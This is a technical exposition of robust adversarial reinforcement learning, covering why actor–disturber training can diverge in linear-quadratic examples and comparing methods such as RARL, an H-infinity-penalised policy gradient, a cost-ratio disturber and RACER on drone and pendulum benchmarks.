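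In other games, small steps do work where full optimisation fails. Tanabe and colleagues give the payoff

y² − x² + αxy,

in which the actor picks x to raise the payoff and the disturber picks y to lower it. (Here α is just a constant.) The solution is x = y = 0. The best replies are x = αy/2 and y = −αx/2, so alternating between them diverges if α is above 2. With α = 3 and a start at y = 1, the players move to x = 1.5, y = −2.25, x = −3.4 and y = 5.1. Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 instead bring them about 15 per cent closer to the solution each time. For this reason, M2TD3 updates both players together.

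Training a neural network can also end at a local optimum, so the disturber may learn an attack that is not the worst one.

A disturber can be too strong as well as too weak. If it can knock a robot over no matter what the robot does, every action has nearly the same return and the actor has little to learn from. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker under RARL and found the torso low, tilted and barely moving in many of them. An actor trained on such steps has seen little of the walking it is supposed to learn.

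### What happens in linear systems

When training fails on a complicated robot, it is hard to tell whether the game or the learning algorithm causes the failure. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar's *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* showed that RARL's alternating scheme could fail even on linear systems with quadratic costs, for which the exact solution is known, and even when both players had exact gradients. The disturber's force was penalized, as in H-infinity control, but had no limit.

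In one of their examples, a single number x grows by a factor of 2.7 at each step if nobody acts. Write k for the actor's feedback gain and ℓ for the disturber's. The next state is

(2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15ℓ)x,

and the cost of the step is (1 + k² − 2.07ℓ²)x². The solution is k = 5.50 and ℓ = 0.88.

Suppose training starts at k = 4.6 and ℓ = 0. The actor then stabilises the system, and x shrinks to 63 per cent of its size at each step. As the disturber improves, it raises ℓ towards 2.47, where x stops shrinking. The cost at that point is about 9.5x² per step, so the total cost is infinite. The disturber's best reply is therefore to destabilise the system, after which the return is undefined and training can't continue.

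A more cautious start can fail too. At k = 6.6, the disturber has a finite best reply, ℓ = −2.56, but if the actor optimises fully against that reply, it lowers k until the system becomes unstable. This happens because the disturber's penalty, here 13.6x² per step, is subtracted from the actor's cost. At k = 2.92, x no longer shrinks and the actor's own cost is only about 9.5x² per step, so its net cost is negative for as long as the deviation lasts.

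Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the solution if the disturber finds its best reply to each new k before the actor takes a single small step. The starting controller must also meet their robust stability condition, which requires its gain from disturbance to error to be below the level set by the penalty. In the example, k must therefore start between about 4.95 and 6.66, whereas any k between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilises the system without a disturber. The initial k of 4.6 fails the condition. The initial k of 6.6 meets it, so that run failed because the actor was updated too far against one disturber.

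If a designer has only an ordinary stabilising controller, Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting it to reduce that gain before the game begins. With this preparation, the run that started at k = 4.6 converged, even when the two players took one step each. In their simulations, other schemes also usually worked from robustly stable starts, but they found some exceptions and have no proof for these schemes.

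The failure at k = 6.6 depends on the penalty, so it can't happen in quite the same way in RARL, where the disturber's force is limited but not penalized. The failure at k = 4.6 is closer to what can happen in RARL, since an untrained robot may fall over at the first hard push.

### Restraining the disturber

Several recent methods are meant to keep the disturber useful without letting it ruin training. Lee and Lee (2025) return to the H-infinity penalty in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, subtracting η²|w|² from the cost that the disturber is trained to raise. Both players follow deterministic policy gradients, so each network changes its output in the direction that is better for that player by the critic's estimates.

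The algorithm also adjusts η during training, raising it when the estimated total cost, including the penalty, is positive and lowering it when the total is negative. But it checks the total only against the trained disturber, not against every disturbance as H-infinity control requires, so the final η may be lower than the true gain.

Lee and Lee tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, which had to follow three paths in random wind. They compared it with standard algorithms, including deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which has no disturber. On one of the paths, the average costs over 500 runs were as follows (lower is better, and the cost includes a bonus for staying in the air, so it can be negative):

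| Maximum wind, m/s | Trained disturber | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −9.20 | −7.63 |
| 10 | −9.00 | −7.41 |
| 15 | −8.49 | −5.95 |
| 20 | −5.04 | 0.18 |

In the lightest wind, DDPG kept the drone closer to its target on all three paths, at 0.12 to 0.13 metres compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the robust policy. In the strongest wind, the robust policy was closer, at 0.21 to 0.22 metres compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for DDPG. The comparison favours the robust method somewhat, because the standard algorithms had trained with random wind of at most 5 m/s. Lee and Lee say that those algorithms did not learn reasonable policies in stronger wind.

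Their 2026 method drops the penalty weight altogether. The disturber instead tries to raise the ratio

(total discounted cost) / (total discounted |w|²).

Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it helps the disturber only if the cost more than quadruples. For a fixed disturber, the actor improves in the same direction as before, because only the disturber's incentive changes.

Taken literally, this ratio can favor weak pushes. Suppose the cost is 10 + F² under a push of size F, and the denominator is F². The ratio is 11 for F = 1 but only 3.5 for F = 2, so the disturber does best to push as little as possible. A constant in the method's update rule weakens this effect near F = 0 but does not remove it. Pushing hard benefits the disturber only where a harder push makes the cost rise abruptly, for instance by causing a fall.

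The results are consistent with this. Lee and Lee (2026) trained 20 policies with each method on two tasks, balancing a single and a double pendulum on a cart. Only the double pendulum's task ends with a penalty when it falls. They replaced the trained disturber with a constant sideways force and measured the average cost. For the double pendulum, whose disturber could push with a force of up to 5 in training, it was:

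| Constant force | Ratio method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of runs with the ratio method and in at least 54 per cent with RARL and the other main alternatives. At 6, the difference between the ratio method and RARL is borderline. At forces up to 2, training against the random pushes, which came from a fixed distribution, prepared the actor better than training against RARL's unrestrained, learned disturber.

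Wu and colleagues restrain the disturber when the robot is in danger. They define a risk R(s) that is zero in safe states and grows as, for example, the torso sinks below a set height. The disturber's reward is −(r + R(s)), so it loses reward by keeping the robot in danger. In a trial on the walker, this gave higher and steadier returns than using a disturber that ignored risk or one that attacked harder in risky states. However, the two players' rewards no longer sum to zero. The disturber is now more of a trainer than an opponent, and it may avoid the states in which the worst case occurs.

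Their method, RACER, also changes how the critics are trained. Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Wu and colleagues argue that strong disturbances make the two estimates diverge, which leaves the lower one far too low. If the true value is 50 and the critics estimate 40 and 60, the actor learns from 40. RACER therefore penalises the squared difference between the two estimates, relative to their typical size.

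For the final test, they froze each trained actor and trained a new disturber against it. This is stricter than reusing the old disturber, although it still gives only an upper bound on the robust value. RACER had the highest average return on all four tasks, but the evidence is weak. On the walker it scored 300 and RARL 258, with standard deviations of about 50 over five runs each, so the gap could be due to chance. On the hopper, an ordinary algorithm with no disturber in training or testing scored 119, while RARL scored 153 under attack. Either training with a disturber helped the hopper learn to stand or the new disturber did little damage, but the standard deviations were above 100, which is too large to tell which explanation is right.

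### Does the robustness carry over to other changes?

A policy trained against pushes may or may not cope with a heavier robot. Lee and Lee's single pendulum gives a direct comparison, because they tested every method under a constant force and, separately, with 15 combinations of pole and cart mass. The table shows the average cost in each case:

| Training | No change | Force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
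|---|---|---|---|
| No disturber (DDPG) | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Replaced commands, α = 0.1 | 4.24 | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Mixed commands, α = 0.1 | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| Ratio method | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Training on random masses protected the actor best against changed masses, but the training masses covered the whole test range. This training never included the force, and it gave the worst protection against it. Random pushes did not prepare the actor for changed masses at all. RARL did about as well as training without a disturber in every column, so these results did not reproduce the advantage under changed mass that Pinto and colleagues reported. The action-robust methods did worse than training without a disturber in every column, although another value of α might have suited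 them better.

For the double pendulum, training against pushes transferred to changed masses in most cases. The ratio method had the lowest cost for eight of nine mass combinations. With a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the replacement method. The ratio method's average cost over all nine combinations was 0.89, compared with 1.28 for random pushes, but that difference could be due to chance.

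Wu and colleagues also tested their policies without a disturber, on simulators with other masses and friction coefficients. RACER had the highest average return on all four robots. A policy can have a high average return over many simulators and still fail badly in one of them, so this result is only weak evidence about the worst case.

The search by Tanabe and colleagues comes closest to measuring a worst case, because it covers the whole range of parameters. With three uncertain parameters, it requires 30 runs of each of 1,000 combinations. The same grid for ten parameters would have ten billion combinations, and forces that can change at every step would make it even larger.
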